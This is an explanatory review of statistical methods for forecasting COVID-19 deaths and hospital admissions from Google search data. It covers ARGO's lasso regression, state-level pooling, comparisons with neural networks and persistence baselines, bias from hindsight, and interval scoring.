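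The equation adds its terms together. Yang and colleagues justified this form for flu with a simple model in which this week's flu level depends on past levels plus a random error, and search volume rises linearly with the current flu level, also with an error. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the level predicted from past flu data and the level inferred from searches, with more weight on the more reliable one. With one query, the weight on each level is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error. If past data predict 100 with a typical error of 10, and searches imply 150 with a typical error of 20, the weights are 80% and 20% and the estimate is 110.

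This picture fits deaths less well because deaths come weeks after the searches. The equation therefore uses a lag to line up searches and deaths, which both follow infections. ARGO for flu took logarithms of the search volumes and applied a similar transformation to the flu level. Ma and Yang's equation uses the untransformed number of deaths, so a ten-point rise in a search index always adds the same number of deaths to the forecast, whether 300 or 3,000 people are dying each day.

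### How the model learns its weights

The model has 41 numbers to estimate and 56 days of deaths to estimate them from. Ordinary regression, which picks the weights that minimise the squared errors, would bend many of those weights to fit accidents in the data. Ma and Yang therefore add a penalty on their size:

$$\min_{\mu,\alpha,\beta,\delta,\gamma}\;\sum_{t=T-55}^{T}\left(y_t-\hat{y}_t\right)^2+\lambda\left(\sum_i|\alpha_i|+\sum_j|\beta_j|+\sum_k|\delta_k|+\sum_r|\gamma_r|\right)$$

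The first part measures how badly the model fits the latest 56 days. The second grows with the absolute size of every weight except the constant, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The published paper has "argmax" in front of this expression, where the preprint has "argmin". "Argmax" must be a misprint, because the errors can grow without limit, so the expression has no maximum.

Statisticians call this an L1 penalty, and the method the lasso. As in ARGO for flu, it sets weak weights to exactly zero, while a penalty on the squares of the weights (L2) only makes them smaller. The difference is easiest to see with one predictor, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. If ordinary regression would give it a weight $b$, the L1 penalty moves that weight towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and stops at zero. An L2 penalty of strength $\eta$ divides it by $1+\eta$. With $\lambda$ and $\eta$ both equal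 to 1, the results are:

| Weight without a penalty | With an L1 penalty | With an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

Under L1, a small weight adds $\lambda$ times its size to the penalty, and the predictor drops out if it improves the fit by less than that. Under L2, the penalty depends on the square of the weight, which is almost nothing for a tiny weight, so every predictor keeps some influence. When Yang and colleagues compared the two on flu data, L1 generally gave smaller errors, and combining them brought no improvement. L1 also gave zero weight to many of the irrelevant queries in their list, such as "march vacation" and "basketball standings".

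The lasso's weights can be unstable when two predictors are nearly the same. Searches for "loss of taste" and "loss of smell" rise and fall together, so the lasso may put most of the weight on one today and on the other next week, with hardly any effect on the forecast. A zero weight therefore doesn't prove that a query is uninformative.

Ma and Yang choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means they fit the model on some of the days, test it on the others, and keep the penalty that gives the best predictions. They use the same $\lambda$ for deaths, cases, searches and weekdays, though each could have had its own. Yang and colleagues had made the same simplification for flu because cross-validation gave very noisy answers with 104 weeks of data. Fifty-six consecutive days contain even less information, since deaths on neighbouring days are so similar.

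The model repeats the whole fit for each new forecast. To learn the weights for a 14-day horizon, it pairs the deaths on each of the last 56 days with the data available 14 days earlier. This window is much shorter than the two-year window that ARGO uses for flu, so the weights adjust faster. But two months often cover only the rise or only the fall of a wave, so the model can reach a peak with weights learned only from the rise.

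Finally, Ma and Yang average each weight over three days, which slightly improved accuracy. They tried smoothing the cases, deaths and searches over seven days instead, but that version was worse at following sudden changes.

### One forecast by hand

Suppose today is day 100, a Tuesday, and the aim is to predict deaths on day 114, also a Tuesday. To keep the sum short, assume the constant is zero and the penalty has left only four other weights nonzero. All the figures are invented.

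| Predictor | Day of the data | Value | Weight | Deaths contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths today | 100 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 400 |
| New cases, 21 days before the target | 93 | 80,000 | 0.006 | 480 |
| "Loss of taste", 24 days before the target | 90 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Tuesday | – | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| **Forecast for day 114** | | | | **1,280** |

The model does the same for days 108 to 113 and adds the seven results to get deaths in the second week.

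Searches account for 300 of the 1,280 deaths forecast here. If the modeller removed the query and refitted the model, the weights on deaths and cases would rise and make up most of the 300.

A false signal would also raise the forecast in this example. If a celebrity's illness had doubled the index to 120 on day 90, the forecast would rise to 1,580, although nobody else had fallen ill. The 56-day refit would eventually reduce the weight of 5, but only after death counts had come in below the forecast.

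### When the horizon is longer than the lag

On day 100, suppose the modeller also wants a forecast for day 128. With a lag of 24 days, the model needs the volume of "loss of taste" on day 104, which hasn't happened yet. Ma and Yang's rule is to use whichever is longer, the lag or the horizon:

$$\hat{O}_k = \max(O_k,\, l)$$

The lag becomes 28 days and the model uses today's volume. The same rule applies to cases, so the 21-day lag also becomes 28. The weights come from a separate regression that uses the longer lags throughout, and might look like this:

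| Predictor | Day of the data | Value | Weight | Deaths contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths today | 100 | 1,000 | 0.45 | 450 |
| New cases, 28 days before the target | 100 | 90,000 | 0.005 | 450 |
| "Loss of taste", 28 days before the target | 100 | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Tuesday | – | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| **Forecast for day 128** | | | | **1,210** |

The weight on "loss of taste" has dropped from 5 to 3 because searches 28 days earlier match deaths less closely than searches 24 days earlier. A longer lead can weaken the match considerably. In the invented eight-week series used above to estimate a lead time, the correlation was 0.99 at the correct shift of two weeks but 0.59 at three weeks, so a forecast three weeks ahead would have had to rely on the weaker relationship.

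For the 23 real queries, the rule matters little in the first three weeks and a great deal in the fourth.

| Days ahead | Queries that keep their own lag | Queries that fall back on today's volume |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22 | 1 |
| 14 | 20 | 3 |
| 21 | 18 | 5 |
| 28 | 7 | 16 |

In a 28-day forecast, seven search terms keep their original lags. They include "coronavirus test" and "coronavirus cases", whose 30-day lags are the least credible, but not "loss of taste" or "loss of smell". All four case terms also take the same value, today's count. Ma and Yang acknowledge that searches become less informative as the horizon grows, and suggest that this could affect their four-week forecasts.

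### Forecasts for individual states

A state produces fewer searches than the country, so Google reports many more zeros for it. Its deaths also depend on what is happening in neighboring states. The national equation did less well when Ma and Yang applied it to each state separately, so they turned to ARGOX (Augmented Regression with GOogle data CROSS space), a method from flu research. Yang, Ning and Kou (2021) had extended ARGO to states in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics*.

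The first remedy is to add search data from the surrounding region, one of ten groups of states that the federal health department uses. The model replaces each state's search volume with a weighted average, two-thirds from the state and one-third from the region. If Google reports 0 for "loss of smell" in a small state on a day when the regional figure is 30, the model uses 10. If the state's figure is 45, the model uses 40.

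For flu, Yang and colleagues built the regional search figure by weighting each state by its population. Ma and Yang add up the state figures without weighting them. If the state figures are shares of all searches, as Google's usually are, this gives a small state as much influence as a large one.

The second remedy is to pool forecasts across states. For each state, the model first makes three rough estimates of the week's deaths. One uses only the state's searches, another uses only the region's, and the third is the national forecast from the equation above. The model then predicts how much the state's deaths will change from the previous week, using four predictors:

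- the change in the state's deaths a week earlier
- the gap between the state estimate and last week's deaths
- the gap between the regional estimate and last week's deaths
- the gap between the national estimate and last week's deaths

This step suits flu, where all the levels are percentages, so national and state figures are directly comparable. Deaths are counts, and the equations as printed subtract a state's deaths from a national total that may be a hundred times larger. The estimates presumably need rescaling by population first.

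The model pools states by using every state's predictors in each state's forecast. A rise in Alabama's predictors can then raise the forecast for Georgia if the two states have tended to move together. The preprint's supplement does this for 45 states, which gives 180 predictors and more than 16,000 variances and covariances. Ma and Yang estimate these from 15 overlapping weeks in the published version and 30 in the preprint.

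There are too few weeks of data to estimate so many numbers reliably, so ARGOX simplifies the problem. It assumes that the errors of the state, regional and national estimates are independent. It also halves every covariance, which weakens the estimated links between states and pulls the forecasts towards the average change. The independence assumption is doubtful because all three estimates use the same 23 queries, so a national news story could push them all up together.

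Forecasts for six states use only the state's own data and the national estimate. The supplement lists Alaska and Hawaii because of their location, and Delaware, Kentucky, Maine and Vermont because their deaths were the least correlated with those elsewhere.

The pooled forecasts for the states do not add up to the national forecast, and the national forecast was the more accurate of the two. Ma and Yang therefore built another version that forces the state figures to match the national total. It covers 49 areas, including Washington, DC, and leaves out Hawaii and Vermont, which had too few deaths for stable estimates. Their solution looks complicated, but it simplifies to a short rule:

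$$\text{constrained forecast} = \text{pooled forecast} + \frac{\text{national total} - \text{sum of pooled forecasts}}{49}$$

If the national total is 7,000 and the pooled forecasts sum to 6,510, the gap is 490 and every state gets 10 more deaths. A forecast of 800 for California becomes 810, which hardly matters, but a forecast of 5 for Wyoming becomes 15. This probably explains why the constrained version did badly in some small states. In Alaska, its RMSE four weeks ahead was 73 deaths, compared with 12 for the pooled version. Dividing the gap in proportion to population or recent deaths would avoid the problem.

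The last step chooses one of three methods for each state: the national equation applied to the state's own data, the pooled version or the constrained version. The model forecasts the next four weeks with whichever method had the lowest mean squared error over the latest 15 weeks. The state's own equation was chosen about 40% of the time, the pooled version about a third and the constrained version about a quarter.

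Choosing a method in this way cannot anticipate a change of phase, because the method that did best while deaths were rising stays in use until its errors accumulate. Ma and Yang also use the chosen method's confidence intervals without allowing for the chance that they chose the wrong method. Their 95% intervals contained the true figure 88% of the time one week ahead and, according to the preprint, 78% of the time four weeks ahead.

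The design makes it easy to add data. Ma and colleagues kept the 23 queries and the 56-day window and added the number of outpatients with flu-like illness, because COVID-19 and flu share symptoms and their waves had moved together. The CDC publishes this number weekly, but the model needs daily data, so they spread each week's patients over seven days in the pattern of COVID-19 cases from a randomly chosen earlier week. They did this 100 times and used the median of the resulting forecasts. For the states, they also added a candidate method that uses flu levels in neighbouring states. The final step selected this method about 34% of the time, more often than any other.

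### Neural networks and other designs

Lampos and colleagues forecast deaths 7 and 14 days ahead with Gaussian processes, which can fit curved relationships and interactions between predictors. These models base a forecast on how closely the present situation resembles earlier ones. One version used deaths over the past six days, and another added searches. The researchers retrained both versions at every step, much as Ma and Yang did.

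Alruily, Ezz and colleagues (2022) used a neural network instead of a linear equation in *Prediction of COVID-19 Transmission in the United States Using Google Search Trends*. Their long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a series one day at a time and carries a set of internal numbers forward. Learned "gates" control how much old information it keeps and how much new information it adds. The network had two LSTM layers, with 128 and 64 units, followed by an ordinary layer of 64 units. It predicted each state's cumulative deaths 7 and 14 days ahead from the last few days of data. Of the windows they tried, from two to nine days, six or seven days worked best for deaths.

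The network's inputs were past deaths and search volumes for up to three of the nine symptoms that Abbas and colleagues had identified. The data ran from March to September 2020. The last 45 days were used for testing, the 45 days before those for choosing between versions of the network, and the rest for training. Symptom searches alone predicted deaths poorly, with average errors of 75% or more. This is unsurprising because the network was predicting a cumulative total, and a week's searches don't show how many people had died before the window began.

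A network of this size has about 120,000 adjustable numbers by the standard formula, compared with 41 in Ma and Yang's national equation. The training period had roughly 6,300 daily figures across all the states, many nearly identical from one day to the next. To guard against overfitting, Alruily and colleagues randomly switched off connections during training and stopped when results on the middle 45 days no longer improved. They still reported that the version with the best results on those days sometimes wasn't the best on the test.

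Forecasters can also condense the search data before feeding them to a neural network. *Forecasting the COVID-19 Epidemic by Integrating Symptom Search Behavior Into Predictive Models* combines searches for several symptoms using principal component analysis, which replaces a group of related series with a few weighted sums of them. It then compares 14-day forecasts from a small neural network and two conventional time-series models. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) forecasts hospital admissions rather than deaths. It reports that while admissions were rising, symptom queries helped an LSTM more than general terms such as "coronavirus" did.

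Yang's group has since widened its methods. In a May 2026 talk, Yang (2026) presented penalised regressions on search data alongside newer work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026), which Yang co-authored, combines searches with official data to predict when outbreaks of several respiratory diseases will begin. Predicting the start of an outbreak may suit search data better than predicting the number of deaths, because the main advantage of search data is that it gives an early signal.

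Ma and Yang accepted that deep learning was gaining an advantage as data on the pandemic accumulated, but defended their linear steps on the ground that anyone can see what each input contributes. In the forecast above, an official who doubted the figure of 1,280 deaths could trace 300 of them to one query on one day and ask what had been in the news. A network with 120,000 weights does not show how much each input added to its forecast.

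## How much do searches add to a forecast based on past cases and deaths?

Tracing 300 forecast deaths to one query does not show that the query made the forecast better. A researcher can find that out by running the same model twice over the same past weeks, once with the search data and once without, and comparing the errors. The two runs must share everything else: the target, the weeks, the training window and the other inputs. The gain from searches is then

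$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with searches}}{\text{error without searches}}$$

so a drop in the average error from 1,000 deaths to 900 is a gain of 10%. The comparison also needs a persistence forecast, because both versions of the model may do worse than simply repeating the latest figure. In that case the gain only measures how far searches repaired a bad model.

### National deaths in the United States

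Ma and Yang ran this test on weekly US deaths from 4 July 2020 to 5 March 2022. They left out earlier months because they had used them to choose the queries and lags. One version of their model used past deaths and cases but no searches, and another used only the 23 search queries. Both kept the weekday terms and 56-day training window of the full model, ARGO. The errors below are in deaths per week.

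| Model | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RMSE** | | | | |
| ARGO (past figures and searches) | 1,780 | 2,183 | 2,906 | 3,610 |
| Past figures only | 1,798 | 2,393 | 3,216 | 4,612 |
| Searches only | 1,846 | 3,040 | 3,869 | 3,664 |
| Persistence | 2,070 | 2,901 | 3,773 | 4,578 |
| **MAE** | | | | |
| ARGO (past figures and searches) | 1,168 | 1,554 | 1,998 | 2,610 |
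| Past figures only | 1,177 | 1,700 | 2,351 | 3,599 |
| Searches only | 1,337 | 1,872 | 2,394 | 2,637 |
| Persistence | 1,461 | 2,144 | 2,946 | 3,602 |

Adding searches to past cases and deaths cut the RMSE of one-week-ahead forecasts by 1%, from 1,798 to 1,780, and that of four-week-ahead forecasts by 22%, from 4,612 to 3,610.

| Error that searches removed | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
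|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1% | 9% | 10% | 22% |
| MAE | 1% | 9% | 15% | 27% |

Searches improve forecasts more at longer horizons, which fits the course of the disease. Most people who will die in the week after a forecast are already seriously ill, and many are already in the case counts. Deaths reported four weeks after the forecast come largely from infections happening at about the time it is made. Case counts do not show those infections yet, so an earlier sign of whether the epidemic is growing is more useful.

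Searches alone did not predict deaths reliably. The search-only model had a lower RMSE than persistence one and four weeks ahead, but a higher one at two and three weeks. Its MAE was lower at every horizon. RMSE gives more weight to large errors, so the model was closer on average but sometimes missed badly. Ma and Yang note that past deaths and cases helped to stop the search-based forecasts from going too high or too low, particularly in the winters of 2020–21 and 2021–22.

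The 22% gain may partly reflect how weak the comparator had become. At four weeks, the model that used only past figures had a slightly higher RMSE than persistence, although its forecasts had a much higher correlation with actual deaths (0.79 against 0.65). This combination usually means that the forecasts got the timing right and the size wrong. The model had probably learned from 56 days of rising or falling deaths and carried the trend too far. Searches may have helped partly by reducing this error, and a model that extrapolated less might have captured some of the same gain without them. However, ARGO also beat persistence by 21% at four weeks, so the improvement did not come only from correcting a bad model.

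The RMSE of the search-only forecasts falls from 3,869 at three weeks to 3,664 at four, which is odd because a more distant forecast should be harder. A few weeks in the big waves probably dominate these averages. The test covers 88 weeks but only a few waves, so the 1% gain at one week is too small to count as a real improvement. Ma and Yang say that all their models tended to lag because they learn from old data. ARGO avoided this lag in almost every week at the one-week horizon, but at longer horizons it did so mainly in 2020.

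The results for individual states are less favourable. When Ma and Yang applied the national equation, including searches, to each state separately, its average MAE was higher than that of persistence at all four horizons (59 deaths against 52 at one week). Their final state method, which picks the best of three models for each state, had an RMSE 11% below persistence at one week and 20% below at four. But their comparison of state methods includes no version without searches, so the improvement could come from sharing information between states or switching between models rather than from searches.

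Ma and Yang also compared searches with new hospital admissions, a harder test than case counts because admissions depend less on testing and come closer to death. For November 2020 to March 2022, they compared persistence with three models based on past deaths and cases: one added admissions, one added searches, and one added both. The model with admissions but no searches was less accurate than either model with searches at every horizon from one to four weeks. Admissions also lost predictive value faster as the horizon grew, which makes sense because a typical older patient who dies does so about 12 days after admission. This is better evidence for searches than the comparison with cases and deaths alone, since a health department that has admissions data would use them.

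### How a weak comparator inflates the gain

A larger gain at short horizons comes from spring 2020. Lampos and colleagues forecast daily deaths in eight countries with Gaussian processes, a method that works by resemblance. The model describes each day by a list of numbers, in this case the deaths on that day and on the six days before it. To make a forecast, it compares today's list with every earlier list and looks at how many people died 7 or 14 days after each of those earlier days. The more an earlier list resembles today's, the more its outcome counts. The usual measure of resemblance between two lists $x$ and $x'$ is

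$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the lists, $\ell$ sets how fast the resemblance fades and $\sigma^2$ sets its maximum. If $\ell$ is 10, two lists that are 10 apart have 61% of the maximum resemblance, while two that are 30 apart have about 1%.

The version with searches adds a second list, the average volume of the chosen queries over the same seven days. It then adds up three resemblances, one for searches, one for deaths and one for both together. The model learns a separate $\sigma$ and $\ell$ for each from the data, so it can give more weight to whichever series has predicted better.

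The test began on 20 April 2020, and the data ended on 24 May. Searches cut the MAE by 33% at 7 days and by 34% at 14 days. Lampos and colleagues also report persistence, and the picture changes when its error is set to 100. (The figures average the eight countries after rescaling, so that the United States does not swamp Greece.)

| Model | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Past deaths only | 157 | 144 |
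| Past deaths and searches | 106 | 95 |
| Persistence | 100 | 100 |

The model that used only past deaths was 57% worse than persistence at 7 days. It beat persistence in one country at each horizon, Greece at 7 days and Australia at 14. Adding searches closed most of this gap, but the full model was still 6% worse than persistence at 7 days and only 5% better at 14.

The deaths-only model performed poorly because it relies on similar situations in past data, and in April 2020 most countries had only a few weeks of data on deaths. When the past data contain nothing similar, forecasts from this kind of model drift back towards a fixed average, which the team had set to zero. This left so much room for improvement that almost any additional series that followed the epidemic could have helped.

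The gain over persistence also varied between countries. The model with searches beat persistence in three of the eight countries at 7 days and in five at 14 days. At 14 days, its error was 23% lower than persistence's in the United Kingdom but 56% higher in Canada. The test lasted five weeks at most and covered a single phase of the epidemic in each country, so it can't show whether searches help when a new wave begins. Lampos and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call persistence a competitive baseline, given how little data they had.

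### More countries and more models

*Short-term forecasting of the COVID-19 pandemic using Google Trends data* (Fantazzini, 2020) extended the test to far more countries. It mainly forecast daily cases in 158 countries, 14 days ahead, in April and May 2020. A second test forecast daily deaths in the 64 countries that had recorded at least 100 deaths. This second test used 19 models, 12 of which included searches on the topics "pneumonia" or "coronavirus".

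A model with searches was the most accurate in 38 of the 64 countries by mean squared error and in 39 by MAE. Because 12 of the 19 models used searches, picking a model at random in each country would have selected a search model in about 40. But four of those 12 were so unstable that they were almost never the most accurate. Without them, the random figure is about 34, so the search models did slightly better than chance.

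A fairer comparison pairs models of the same type. ARIMA models predict a series from its own recent values and errors. Fantazzini fitted four of them to deaths, then added searches for "pneumonia" from 14 days earlier to the same four. By mean squared error, the versions with searches were best in 25 countries and those without in 13. By mean absolute error, the figures were 28 and 12. For cases the advantage was proportionally smaller, at 49 countries to 36 by squared error and 45 to 34 by absolute error. This suggests that searches add something to forecasts of deaths, though the counts don't show how much.

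Fantazzini also tested whether the differences in accuracy were statistically significant, using a procedure called the model confidence set. It removes the worst model, one at a time, until the differences among the remaining models are no longer significant. For deaths, one ARIMA model without searches remained in the set in 61 of the 64 countries, and the same model with searches added remained in 60. Two months of data were too few to show which was better.

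The Granger causality test checks whether past searches improve a model that already contains past deaths. They did in 30 to 42 of the 64 countries, depending on how Fantazzini handled trends in the data. Despite its name, the test does not show causation. It measures how well the model fits the data used to build it, and a good fit is easier to achieve than a good forecast.

The comparison of US states by Shishkin, Kuzmin and colleagues, in *Enhancing the accuracy of COVID-19 incidence and mortality predictions using Google Trends*, comes closer to a general test of whether the choice of model matters. They predicted monthly cases and deaths two months ahead in all 50 states and Washington, DC, between 2020 and 2022. They used three very different models, each with and without searches:

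- ARIMA
- Prophet, a tool from Facebook's data scientists that adds up a trend, a seasonal pattern and the effects of special dates
- XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before

Adding searches for "covid test" reduced the median error of all three models' case forecasts in most runs. The gains for death forecasts were small and inconsistent. Prophet improved only when it had at least 28 months of training data. (The paper gives this period in weeks, but its data are monthly.) XGBoost improved somewhat with short training periods and did poorly with long ones.

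We can conclude little about symptom searches from the weak result for deaths, because Shishkin and colleagues predicted deaths from searches for funeral words instead, such as "burial", "coffin", "cremation" and "obituary". People usually search for these after someone has died, so there is no reason to expect the searches to rise before deaths do. The team adds that American families often get guidance directly from hospitals and funeral companies, and that searches for "coffin" can jump at Halloween. Monthly data would also have hidden most of symptom searches' lead of about three weeks.

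The gains for cases are probably overstated as well. The team ranked the queries by their correlation with cases over the whole three years, including the months that the models then had to predict. The ranking also matched searches with cases in the same month, but an ARIMA or Prophet forecast that uses a same-month query needs the search volume of a month that has not happened yet. If the models received the real figures for those months, they were estimating cases from current searches, which is easier than forecasting. The XGBoost models used only the previous six months of searches, so they did not need future search volumes. A high correlation also did not guarantee that a query was useful. "Covid omicron" ranked near the top but made most of the forecasts worse, since nobody had searched for it before late 2021.

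*Forecasting the COVID-19 Epidemic by Integrating Symptom Search Behavior Into Predictive Models* covered nine countries and condensed symptom searches into a few weighted sums. It measured forecast errors in a composite score, the weighted sum that best summarises all the input series, rather than in deaths or cases. For forecasts of up to 14 days, adding searches cut the median RMSE by 17%, from 1.87 to 1.56.

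The two numbers are hard to compare because adding searches to the inputs changes the score itself, so the models may have been predicting slightly different things. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.90 to 2.49 with searches and from 1.09 to 2.95 without, a heavy overlap. Averaging the data over seven days made much more difference than adding searches, cutting the median error from 2.27 to 0.90. The comparison included no persistence forecast, and the researchers timed each forecast to end at the peak or low point of a wave, which no one could have done during the epidemic.

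### Hospital admissions

Searches should be more useful for predicting hospital admissions than deaths over short horizons, because admission comes sooner after the first symptoms. In *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) adapted ARGO to predict weekly US admissions during 2021. They compared it mainly with an autoregressive model that used only the previous seven days of admissions.

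| National RMSE (admissions per week) | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 4,668 | 14,011 |
| Autoregressive model | 6,408 | 15,751 |
| Persistence | 10,528 | 19,831 |

ARGO's error was 27% lower than the autoregressive model's one week ahead and 11% lower two weeks ahead. For individual states, it was 12% and 6% lower. The gain shrank as the horizon grew, unlike in the forecasts of deaths. Ten of the eleven chosen queries had optimal lags of only 4 to 9 days, so for a forecast 14 days ahead, the best-matching searches had not happened yet and the model had to use today's.

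These gains can't be attributed to searches alone, because ARGO also used recent case counts and the share of people vaccinated, and the state version used admissions in neighbouring states. The autoregressive model used none of these data. Cases alone could explain part of the difference, since they normally rise before admissions do. A model with cases and vaccinations but without searches would have shown how much the searches added.

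### Do searches predict the epidemic, or the epidemic searches?

A search series can improve a forecast even if it is partly a reaction to the news. If reported cases make people curious about loss of smell, cases should also help to predict searches. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (Velichko and Mahmoud, 2026) tested both directions with identical models. It paired Google queries with cases, hospital patients, the share of tests that were positive, vaccinations and the strictness of government restrictions, but not with deaths.

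For each pair of series, Velichko and Mahmoud used a model made of small decision trees to predict one series for each of the next 14 days. One version used only the last 14 days of the series it was predicting, and the other also used the last 14 days of the partner series. They trained the models on the first 60% of a 400-day window, tested them on the rest, then moved the window forward by one day and repeated the process. They then swapped the two series and ran everything again. The table converts their average results into percentage changes in RMSE, so a negative figure means that the partner series helped. The last column gives the share of windows in which searches helped to predict the outcome.

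| Query and outcome | Searches added to a forecast of the outcome | Outcome added to a forecast of searches | Windows in which searches helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "loss of smell" and US cases | −10% | +2% | 64% |
| "covid vaccine" and US vaccinations | −3% | +16% | 58% |
| "loss of smell" and world cases | −2% | +2% | 31% |
| "lockdown" and US restrictions | −1% | +23% | 73% |
| "covid symptoms" and US hospital patients | +2% | +10% | 57% |
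| "covid test" and US test positivity | +7% | −2% | 18% |
| "covid symptoms" and world cases | +10% | +20% | 24% |
| "flu" and US cases | +15% | +24% | 35% |

In seven of the eight pairs, searches were more useful for predicting the outcome than the outcome was for predicting searches. But in three of those seven, adding searches made forecasts of the outcome worse, and adding the outcome made forecasts of searches worse still. In three others, searches cut the error by only 1% to 3%. The one sizeable gain came from using searches for "loss of smell" to predict US cases. It grew from about 1% one day ahead to 18% at 14 days, which fits the idea that people search for this symptom well before their test results enter the statistics. Searches for "covid vaccine" improved forecasts of vaccinations most at about seven days ahead, by about 5%, and hardly at all at 14 days.

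The exception was test positivity. Adding "covid test" made forecasts of it steadily worse, by 15% at 14 days, while adding positivity improved forecasts of "covid test" searches by 6% at the same horizon. People may have searched for tests because they had heard that infections were rising, although the result does not prove this. Adding "covid symptoms" did not improve forecasts of the number of patients in hospital. This is consistent with the gain for admissions, because the number of patients changes slowly from day to day and its own past already predicts it well.

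Velichko and Mahmoud argue that RMSE is incomplete, and they add a measure of how evenly a model's errors spread over the range of possible sizes. On this measure, searches for "covid test" had a strong effect on forecasts of positivity. That pairing scored 98 out of 100 on their combined ranking, just behind the pairing of "loss of smell" searches with cases. The high score would not help a health department, because the forecasts were less accurate. Searches for "flu" also affected the measure, though Velichko and Mahmoud had included them to test a query with no specific link to COVID-19.

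Even the result for loss of smell was measured against a weak model. In one example window from the paper, the model without searches had an RMSE of about 29,800 cases for a forecast one day ahead. The target was a seven-day average, so tomorrow's value shares six of its seven days with today's. For the average to change by 29,800 overnight, tomorrow's count would have to differ by about 209,000 from the count a week earlier. The test days fell between March and August 2022, when the United States typically reported far fewer cases than that in a day. A persistence forecast, which repeats the latest figure, would almost certainly have been much more accurate than either model one day ahead. Fourteen days ahead, adding searches cut the error in the same window by 35%, from 50,700 to 33,100. Without a persistence forecast for comparison, though, there is no way to tell how much of that gain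 came from correcting a bad model.

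## Do the gains hold up in real time and against the best forecasts?

Even a comparison with a good baseline can mislead if researchers make it after the event, because they then have information that nobody had when the forecast was due. That information usually makes a model look more accurate than it would have been in real time.

### What hindsight adds to a test

Revised death counts are one source of hindsight. The invented figures below show weekly deaths in one state as they looked at different times.

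| Week ending | Known on 7 November | Known on 14 November | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 700 | 760 | 800 |
| 14 November | – | 740 | 860 |

On 14 November a forecaster sees weekly deaths falling from 760 to 740, although the final figures show a rise from 800 to 860. If 920 people die in the following week, a persistence forecast made that day, which repeats the latest figure, is off by 180. A researcher who rebuilds the forecast a year later from the final figures finds an error of only 60. A test on vintage data avoids this problem by recreating each past forecast using only the data that were public on that date, both to fit the model and to make the prediction.

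Real revisions can be this large. In *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, Rosenfeld and Tibshirani (2021) draw on their work at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University group that compiled COVID-19 data. For many signals that Delphi derived from medical insurance claims, the first estimate typically differed from the final value by more than 10%, and estimates took about 30 days to come within 5%. Revisions to official case counts were less regular and so harder to allow for. Reinhart and colleagues, also at Delphi, recorded both the day each figure in their database describes and the day they issued it. Researchers can therefore retrieve the data as they stood on any past date, which makes vintage tests possible.

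Tests on final data may understate how much searches would add to a live forecast. The newest death and case counts are the least complete, so a test on final data uses better counts than a forecaster would have had at the time. Google has no reason to revise its symptom figures after releasing them, so the search data should be the same in both.

Searches look like better predictors than they are when a researcher picks the queries that best matched past deaths and then tests them on the same period. Ma and Yang avoided most of this problem by fixing their queries and lags on data up to June 2020 and testing from July. Their death and case counts were also close to those available at the time, because they came from a newspaper database that did not revise past figures. Later results may still have influenced the design. For example, Ma and Yang averaged each weight over three days because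 this slightly improved accuracy, and they probably measured the improvement on the same weeks that they used for the test. If they downloaded the search data at the end of the study, it would also differ somewhat from what a forecaster would have seen, because Google's sample varies between downloads, as *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends* describes.

Finally, search data can arrive too late to use. A one-week publication delay would remove about a third of a 22-day lead over deaths. Most of the queries chosen by Wang and colleagues led hospital admissions by 4 to 9 days, and the same delay would remove nearly all of that lead.

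### Scoring a forecast and its uncertainty

MAE and RMSE judge only a forecast's central figure, but a hospital also needs to know how bad things might get. Forecasters therefore publish prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score them. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

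$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term is the width of the interval, so vague forecasts cost something. The other two penalise an outcome outside the interval, in proportion to the distance. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ intervals with the error of the median forecast $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

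A lower score is better. Suppose three forecasters each predict 1,000 deaths and give one 80% interval ($K=1$, $\alpha=0.2$). The third is so sure of the figure that the interval has no width.

| Forecast | 80% interval | WIS if 1,050 people die | WIS if 1,300 people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 900–1,100 | 30 | 247 |
| Cautious | 600–1,400 | 70 | 153 |
| Certain | 1,000–1,000 | 50 | 300 |

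When 1,300 people die, the outcome is 200 above the confident forecaster's interval. The interval score is 200 for the width plus 10 × 200 for the miss, or 2,200. The WIS is (0.5 × 300 + 0.1 × 2,200) / 1.5, or about 247. The cautious forecaster has a better score here but a worse one when 1,050 people die. The certain forecaster's WIS equals the absolute error, which is 50 for 1,050 deaths and 300 for 1,300, so the WIS extends the MAE to forecasts with ranges.

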